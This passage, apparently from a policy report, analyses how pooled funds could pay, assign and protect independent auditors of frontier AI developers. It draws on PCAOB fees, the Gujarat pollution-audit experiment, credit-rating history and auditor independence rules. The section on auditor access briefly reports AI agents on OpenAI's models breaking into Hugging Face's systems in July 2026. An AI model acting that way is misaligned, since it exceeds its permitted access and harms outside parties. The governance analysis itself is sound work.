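| E | $20 billion | 4 | $1.19 million | $2.94 million |

A fee based on use seems fairer to A, but it gives every developer a reason to save $700,000 by describing a new model as a minor update. Under a fee based on size, one more audit costs E only about $35,000, so E has little to gain by avoiding it. For audits that protect the public, the fee based on size is the better choice, even though A then pays for some of its rivals' audits.

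However, a fee based on size could destroy a voluntary fund. A pays $9.52 million for eight audits that it could buy directly for $5.6 million. If A leaves, the other four have to cover 22 audits and all the shared work, and B's fee rises to $7.58 million for audits it could buy for $4.9 million. B then has a stronger reason to leave than A had, and the same happens with C and then D. E is left alone, paying twice the price of its own audits.

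A developer would stay if customers or investors valued an assigned audit enough to make up the difference, which for A is $3.92 million a year. Under a fee by use, A would save only $1.12 million by leaving, so a voluntary fund should charge by use, even though some developers will relabel their models. A compulsory fund can charge by size because developers can't leave.

Even a compulsory fund would depend on very few payers. The PCAOB sent its first bills to about 8,500 companies and investment funds, so it could survive a few refusals. If developer A withheld its size-based fee, the AI fund would lose 40% of its income from large developers, which would pay for more than 13 audits. The fund should collect fees before the year starts and keep a reserve of perhaps a full year's fees.

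Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund its Oversight Board for six years. The board is an outside body that hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta cannot take the money back, but the board still relies on the company to add more.

Whoever approves the budget can also exert pressure. For 2026 the PCAOB's fee fell by 18.4% and its budget by 9.4%. The SEC, which approves that budget, was seeking savings, and there may have been real savings to make. But an AI fund's budget could be cut in the same way if its overseer sympathised with a developer that had just received a critical report. A legislature could guard against this by fixing a minimum budget for several years.

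Federal budget rules can also limit the spending of fee income. Under a law on automatic spending cuts, the PCAOB has to hold back 5.7% of its 2026 budget, or $20.6 million, although it can use the $22.8 million it held back in 2025.

### What to base the fee on

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission charges very large online platforms for the cost of supervising them. It bases the fee on each service's average monthly users, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU court annuls decision on DSA fees* (2025). The fee also depends on profits, and Meta and TikTok each faced a charge of 0.05% of worldwide net income, according to InnovationAus' *Meta, TikTok win challenge against EU tech fees, forcing regulators to recalculate*. The two companies complained that loss-making rivals with many users paid nothing, as Arbiterz's *Meta, TikTok Win EU Tech Fee Court Battle*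 reported.

That exemption would matter far more in AI. Anthropic, one of the most important developers, made a large loss in the first half of 2026, so it would pay nothing under a fee on profits.

Capital spending is a better basis, but it misses developers that rent their computers. For example, Anthropic's contract with SpaceX's AI business might hardly show up in Anthropic's capital spending. Market value, which the PCAOB uses, would charge Google for its advertising business and is hard to establish for a private company. The fairest basis may be spending on computing power for general-purpose AI, whether the developer owns the chips or rents them. Officials would need to check the figures, since a company that uses the same chips for other services could understate how much it spends on AI.

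Companies may challenge whatever basis a legislature chooses for a fee. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025) and a parallel case brought by Meta, the General Court of the European Union annulled the European Commission's fee decisions for 2023. The court did so because the Commission had set out its method of counting users in the decisions themselves, rather than in a separate "delegated act" as EU law required.

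The court found no error in the companies' obligation to pay and kept the fees in force temporarily, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union. It gave the Commission up to 12 months to correct the procedure and upheld the Commission's right to use a common counting method, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. An AI law could avoid such a dispute by putting the fee formula in the statute.

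### Keeping small developers in the market

A flat fee would favour established companies, but charging only large developers, in proportion to their spending, would largely solve this. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill before Congress, reserves its strictest requirements for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, according to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. If a fund used the same threshold and charged 0.006% of yearly AI development spending, a company that just met the spending threshold would owe about $200,000 a year, and smaller developers would owe nothing.

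Waiting for an auditor is a bigger threat to a new company. The same commentary, which expresses doubts about the bill, describes a hypothetical system in which only three firms can inspect and every appointment takes nine months. The administrator of a pooled fund would control the queue, and large developers that supplied most of the money might expect to go first. The administrator could publish waiting times and reserve some places for small developers, who would have ten of the 40 in the worked example. The bill would also have GAO examine the market for auditors every year, including its capacity and any barriers to entry.

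### What drug fees did to speed and safety

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s reviews of their products. Kalkar and colleagues like this arrangement because the agency makes the decisions even though the companies pay. But the fees came with target dates for the FDA's decisions, and the agency negotiates new goals with the industry before Congress renews the programme every five years.

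GAO reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. It also found that companies had withdrawn for safety reasons 3.5% of the new drugs approved between 1993 and 2000, compared with 3.1% of those approved in the eight years before. That difference is about one drug, too small to suggest that the fees made medicines less safe.

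The deadlines are more worrying. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. Even if the finding is right, the programme as a whole may have done more good than harm. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs led to the loss of at most about 56,000.

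The public gains less from getting an AI model three weeks earlier than patients gain from getting a good drug a year earlier, especially if a similar model is already on sale, so an AI fund has less reason to accept extra risk for speed. It could still promise developers a starting date and a normal length for each audit. If the auditor has not finished within that time, the result should be "insufficient evidence" rather than approval.

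### Developers in other countries

A country can charge foreign companies that want to use its markets. When a Canadian company lists its shares in both Canada and the United States, the PCAOB bases the company's fee on the value of all its shares of that class, including those held and traded in Canada. The EU also charges TikTok, whose owner is Chinese. An AI fee could apply to any developer above the threshold that sells its models in the country, wherever it trains them.

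If several countries charged developers for audits, a developer might pay for the same audit several times. Governments could avoid that by recognising each other's audits and dividing the fee, but they would have to trust each other's auditors. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called for an American-led standards body for frontier AI. Lawfare noted that allies might be reluctant to accept an American body with industry funding as an international standard-setter. A fund with officials from several countries among its administrators might be easier to accept, though slower to set up.

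A fee based on sales would collect nothing from a foreign developer that publishes its model's weights and sells nothing in the country. But an auditor can download and test such a model without the developer's permission, and the fund could pay for this out of its public contribution. The auditor would have no access to the developer's staff or training records, and it could not start until the model was released.

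## How to choose, pay and protect the auditor

A pooled fund can stop developers from choosing their own auditors, but its administrator still has to pick auditors, decide what to pay them for and catch poor work. The strongest evidence on how to do this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat requires many polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their air and water pollution each year and report to the state regulator. Normally the factory chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative for two years at 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned 233 factories to the new system and left the other 240 in the old one.

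To find out how much the factories really polluted, engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. These "backchecks" showed that auditors in the old system wrongly reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the backchecks found that 59% did. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, well below the cost of a proper one, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

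In the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees ($900) from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. The colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned more.

Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Audit firms that worked in both systems at once reported more pollution in the new one, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors. But some false reporting continued. In the new system, 39% of auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of backchecks.

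The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mostly because the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, cut their pollution. The size of the fall is uncertain, since capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit barely changed.

### What payment alone cannot explain

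Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so their experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from paying auditors out of a central pool. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If nobody checks the work, an auditor can take a higher fee without doing more. Checks are a weak incentive while factories can still hire auditors known for leniency. Random assignment is not enough if the fee does not cover the measurements.

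There is some separate evidence for two of the parts. The accuracy bonus started a year after the other changes, and reported pollution then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, which suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest. This evidence is weaker than the main result because every auditor in the new system became eligible at once, so the rise may reflect something else that changed that year. Tentative evidence also suggests that the risk of a backcheck mattered on its own. Late in the experiment, the colleges began backchecking factories in the old system too, and auditors there reported more accurately after a recent backcheck.

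Gujarat's old system for auditing factories had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose it. Auditors still misreported 29% of readings. Rotation and the threat of punishment seem to achieve little when the client picks the next auditor and nobody repeats the measurements.

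The project also tested extra government inspections. A preliminary analysis in its policy report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), found that doubling inspections from two to four a year led to more citations but no significant fall in pollution. The researchers think too many steps still separated an inspection from a penalty. Paying for more AI audits is likewise likely to achieve little unless someone acts on the findings.

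AI audits are harder to recheck than factory emissions readings, because a model's score depends on the software around it and the developer may change the model between tests. A fund could require the developer to keep an unaltered copy of the audited version, then have another team rerun a sample of the tests. A recheck by four people over three weeks would cost about $81,000 at IFP's rate. Rechecking eight of the 40 audits in the pooled-fund example would cost about $650,000 a year, or 2.3% of the audit budget. An opinion about how well a developer manages risk would be harder to recheck than a test result.

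### When bond issuers started paying for ratings

Credit ratings provide evidence on the effect of who pays alone. The rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its bond ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same switch four years earlier. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds from 1971 to 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before S&P switched and no different afterwards.

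The average increase in S&P's ratings was about a fifth of a rating category, enough to save an issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest at the time. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating, which suggests a conflict of interest.

Higher ratings can also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults once issuers paid them. It attributes this to the additional private information that agencies got through their contracts with issuers. AI auditors need private information too, but a law or a fund's rules can give them access to it without making the developer their client.

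Changing who pays can also replace one bias with another. Preliminary research in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) suggests that agencies paid by investors may adjust their ratings to suit those clients, although scrutiny from sophisticated investors limits the problem.

### Four ways to pay an auditor

| Payment | How an auditor can earn more | Main weakness |
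|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | Spend less on the work | Cutting corners pays unless someone checks |
| Milestones | Finish each stage sooner | A finished report may still be wrong |
| Accuracy bonus | Match the results of repeat tests | Another team has to be able to repeat the tests |
| Bounty for failures | Find more faults, or exaggerate them | The auditor earns nothing when developers behave well |

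With a flat fee, the auditor earns the same whatever it finds, but it also keeps whatever it doesn't spend. An auditor that put five people on the reference audit instead of ten would save $269,000. If the fund rechecked 20% of audits and took back the whole $700,000 fee whenever it caught an auditor doing this, the auditor's expected loss would be only $140,000, so cheating would still pay. To deter this, the fund would have to recheck more than 38% of audits or make auditors afraid of losing future work, a fear that is stronger if the normal fee includes a reasonable profit.

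Kalkar and colleagues favour payment by milestones. This helps a small auditor pay its staff during a long job and lets the fund stop paying if the work stalls. To discourage rushed work, the fund could hold back perhaps 15% of the fee until a reviewer has inspected the evidence.

The Gujarat bonus scheme paid the least accurate quarter of auditors 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500. On the same scale, an auditor would earn $544,000, $622,000 or $817,000 for the reference audit. The lowest payment would be $156,000 less than the auditor's costs, which might bankrupt a small auditor that had made an honest mistake. Ranking also makes little sense with only three or four auditors, because one has to come last even if all do good work. An AI fund should pay a fee that covers costs, plus a bonus for meeting a fixed standard of accuracy.

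A bounty encourages an auditor to search hard, but also to report one weakness as several. Kalkar and colleagues rule out bounties, in line with their principle that neither an auditor nor its staff should have an interest in a particular result.

### Why bounties can drive out good auditors

A bounty has another flaw. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) uses game theory to model a government that wants good auditors but cannot tell them from poor ones. Each auditor decides whether to invest in better tools and staff. Each AI company sees its auditor's choice before deciding how to behave. A company can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when its auditor is good. Over time, auditors and companies copy their highest-earning peers.

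In the main example, being a good auditor costs one extra unit of money per company. A good auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and a poor auditor never does. The government can pay a bounty of 1.2 units for each unsafe company an auditor catches. Or it can pay every auditor 1.2 units and take the money back if it learns that the auditor missed an unsafe company. The table shows what the auditor is left with on average.

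| How companies behave | Bounty, good auditor | Bounty, poor auditor | Payment that can be taken back, good auditor | Payment that can be taken back, poor auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is good | −1.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty fails when companies respond to the quality of the audit. A good auditor makes them behave safely, so it catches nobody and loses the money it invested. It then stops investing, and the companies become unsafe again. Raising the bounty doesn't help, because the auditor still has no failures to report. Under the other scheme, which Bova et al. call a "Vigilant Incentive", a good auditor keeps its payment as long as it deters unsafe behaviour, while a poor one must return it. They found that combining this scheme with a bounty made it less effective.

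The scheme has limits even within the model. If companies are always safe, a poor auditor earns more than a good one, so auditors can become complacent. If companies are always unsafe, even a good auditor loses money, because it keeps the payment only when it catches both of two competing companies, which has a 36% chance of happening. The benefits are weaker with 10 AI companies than with 50, which matters because only a few companies develop frontier models. When the risks are low, the payments can also lead auditors to slow companies down unnecessarily.

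The government also has to find out what auditors missed. Bova et al. assume that it monitors AI incidents, but repeat tests can reveal mistakes before they lead to a disaster. Under a sensible contract, the government would pay a flat fee in stages and recover part of it if a repeat test found a fault that a competent auditor should have caught. An auditor should not have to repay money for missing something that nobody could have detected at the time.

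### Existing rules on independence

Good incentives will not help much if the auditor hopes to sell the developer something else. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, a September 2026 open letter, sets conditions for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. The forum is a group of twelve research organisations, several of which would do such work. The letter came from more than 100 researchers and by October had more than 200 signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

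The table compares the letter with two laws. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The audit covers those services' legal duties, so Article 37 is only an example to draw on for audits of AI before release. The entries for California's AB 1405 are based on a legal summary published by Mondaq.

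| | California AB 1405 | EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Open letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law; covered auditors must register from 2029 | Law in operation for online platforms | Proposed conditions for AI companies |
| Other business with the company | Barred if it would reasonably be expected to impair objectivity | No related non-audit services for 12 months before or after the audit | No other significant commercial business |
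| Pay tied to findings | No separate ban listed | Barred | Barred |
| Past roles | Nobody who was responsible for the audited subject at the company in the past 12 months | General ban on conflicts of interest | Evaluators disclose and mitigate conflicts |
| Rotation | None listed | At most ten years in a row | None, but several evaluators at once |
| Access | None listed | All relevant data and premises, and answers to questions | Broad access |
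| Publication | Sets the report's contents; no duty to publish listed | The company publishes the report without confidential parts | Evaluator has full editorial control |

California forbids auditors to evaluate their own earlier work and requires them to keep their reports for at least ten years. Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered the state to open its register in 2027, more than a year early. Licensed accountants in good standing automatically satisfy some of the independence and reporting rules, which could give large accounting firms an advantage over specialist AI auditors.

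The AI Evaluator Forum also has a longer standard for outside evaluations, called AEF-1. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman writes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose whether a competitor of the audited company owns part of the evaluator, but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator. He also finds the standard weak on ties between family members, friends and colleagues.

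### Turning the rules into contract terms

A fund that hires auditors can set stricter and clearer terms than these texts do. Article 37 bans only services related to the audited subject, so a firm could examine a platform's safety while selling it tax advice. The open letter would rule out a large contract of that kind but does not define "significant". The fund's contract could require that the auditor do no other paid work for the developer or its affiliates from a year before the audit until a year after. That would exclude Accenture and many other large consulting firms from auditing Anthropic. Kalkar and colleagues would also stop auditors from selling advice on how to fix the faults they find. Such sales would reward auditors for finding faults, since each one would be a chance to sell more advice.

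Nobody on the audit team should own shares in the developer. Kalkar and colleagues endorse guidance under which people step aside if they or their immediate family hold shares directly. Now that anyone can buy Anthropic shares on the stock market, auditors will need to declare their holdings regularly. A contract should probably exempt broad index funds, because otherwise almost anyone with a pension could be ineligible.

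A nonprofit auditor's donors can own shares in AI companies too, and Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets them do so without disclosing it. California will require the auditors it designates as IVOs to report each year on funding sources relevant to their independence. A public sponsor could ask every nonprofit bidder to disclose its main donors' stakes in the developers it would audit.

Cooling-off periods need to cover future jobs as well as past ones. According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting work and pending offers. He gives the hypothetical example of a company that offers its evaluator a job at four times the salary during the evaluation. A contract could bar auditors from discussing jobs with the developer during the audit and from working for it for a year afterwards. A much longer ban might discourage good people from becoming auditors.

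Cooling-off periods don't address the close ties in a field where most people know one another. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes how staff and board members move between AI companies, evaluators and the charities that fund them. For example, the chief executive of the evaluator Guidelight used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Such a career doesn't prove bias, and experience inside a developer can make someone a better auditor, but people with similar backgrounds may overlook the same problems. The open letter proposes using several evaluators with different expertise and letting them say publicly where they disagree.

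An auditor that gets half its income from one developer has a strong financial reason not to upset it. Neither Article 37 nor the letter's independence condition limits that share. A 25% limit would require every auditor to have at least four clients, which is difficult when there are only a few large developers. A pooled fund removes the dependence on any one developer, but the fund may then be the auditor's only client. The fund should let auditors do other work, such as testing AI products for hospitals or banks, so that they can survive without its assignments.

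Rotating auditors costs money because each new one has to learn how the developer works. If that took two of the eight weeks in the reference audit, it would use about $135,000 of staff time, or an average of $45,000 a year with annual audits and a new auditor every three years. Article 37's ten-year limit seems far too long for AI, but changing auditors every year would waste much of their time. Three years is a reasonable compromise if another team rechecks some of the work in between.

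### Access, time and the right to publish

A developer can put pressure on an auditor without paying it. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research then went to OpenAI to investigate. They planned to spend two days there but needed six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of the agents' records only on the last visit.

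The researchers praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them and stood by their findings. They also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. METR takes no money from AI companies, so an auditor can refuse a developer's money and still need its permission.

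On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. At IFP's rate their time would cost $700,000, about 30% more than the staff time in the reference audit. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove findings simply because they are unfavourable, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

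These terms are better than a simple confidentiality agreement, but OpenAI keeps a lot of control. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons and selects the employees Apollo may interview. In many cases, OpenAI also approves the individual members of the evaluators' teams. Mother Jones is not a neutral observer, because its parent company has sued OpenAI.

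Evaluators had to bargain for the right to publish. In September, Anthropic's chief executive said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI promised them editorial independence. In early October, people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had been seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own conclusions and publications, but that it would comment on and approve reports by new ones. That condition would most affect the new auditors that public money is meant to help.

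Developers have real secrets, which evaluators could take with them if they moved to a rival. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose that a neutral arbitrator make binding decisions when a developer refuses to hand over information. The developer and the body that oversees auditors would receive the full report, and the public would get a statement of the result and its limits.

A contract could extend the arbitrator's role to settling disputes over what is published. The developer would have, say, ten working days to propose cuts to the audit report, and the published version would mark every cut. The contract should also list the records and staff the auditor needs, and extend the audit's deadline by a day for each day the developer is late in providing them.

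### Pressure from the government

A government that pays the auditor can put the same kinds of pressure on it as a developer can. CAISSI is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). The centre had also stopped publishing and had no permanent leader.

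None of this proves that anyone changed a test result, but a temporary leader is in a weak position to release a finding that the White House dislikes. An administration might press for a good result for a model its armed forces use, or a bad one for a company that has criticised it. When a centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it found no problems, ran no tests or withheld the results.

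Being close to the White House may bring the centre influence and money. Both matter, because a test cannot prevent a dangerous release if nobody in power pays attention to it, and the centre's budget is small for the job it has to do. However, the White House can receive test results promptly without supervising the people who produce them.

Private auditors that depend on public money are also exposed to pressure. If an agency stops sending work to an auditor whose findings it dislikes, other auditors will notice, so the agency can influence reports without asking anyone to change them.

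### Protecting auditors from the public payer

Multi-year funding makes it harder for a legislature to punish an auditor by cutting its next budget. In the pooled-fund example, the public share was $9.8 million a year, so a legislature could provide three years' worth, $29.4 million, at the start. It could still take back any unspent money, so the fund should commit much of the money early, in contracts the fund can cancel only for reasons stated in advance, such as a security breach or a failed quality review.

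The people who run the fund need fixed terms long enough that one president cannot appoint most of them. In a single four-year term, a president would appoint four of five members if they served staggered five-year terms, but only four of nine if they served staggered nine-year terms. This works only if the president cannot dismiss members early, which recent Supreme Court decisions have made harder to guarantee for federal agencies. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body overseeing auditors could sit outside government, partly to protect it from political change. Meta similarly cannot end an Oversight Board member's contract without the consent of separate trustees, who serve fixed terms.

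Published assignment rules make favouritism easier to spot. Duflo and colleagues recommended that Gujarat's regulator assign auditors centrally and at random. An AI fund could publish a list of the auditors qualified for each type of audit, exclude those with conflicts of interest and draw one of the rest in public. An official who wanted a lenient auditor would have to tamper with the list or the draw. To prevent officials from holding back a report by doing nothing, the fund could also fix a publication date when it assigns the audit and allow a delay only if the arbitrator agrees that publishing would create a security risk.

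Outsiders also have to check the fund. Kalkar and colleagues want an independent auditor to examine its accounts every year and publish the results. In the United States, GAO could go further and review a sample of assignments, cancelled contracts and delayed reports. The body that oversees auditors would check the quality of a random sample of audits, the most important audits, and any that had prompted credible complaints. An auditor with serious or repeated failings would get no new assignments while the body reconsidered its status.

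In Kalkar and colleagues' design, the administrator who pays the auditors needs to see only proof that they have completed each stage, not their findings. This gives the administrator much less opportunity to reward a convenient result. The administrator can still pay a bonus for accuracy if the reviewers who repeat the tests send it only a score.
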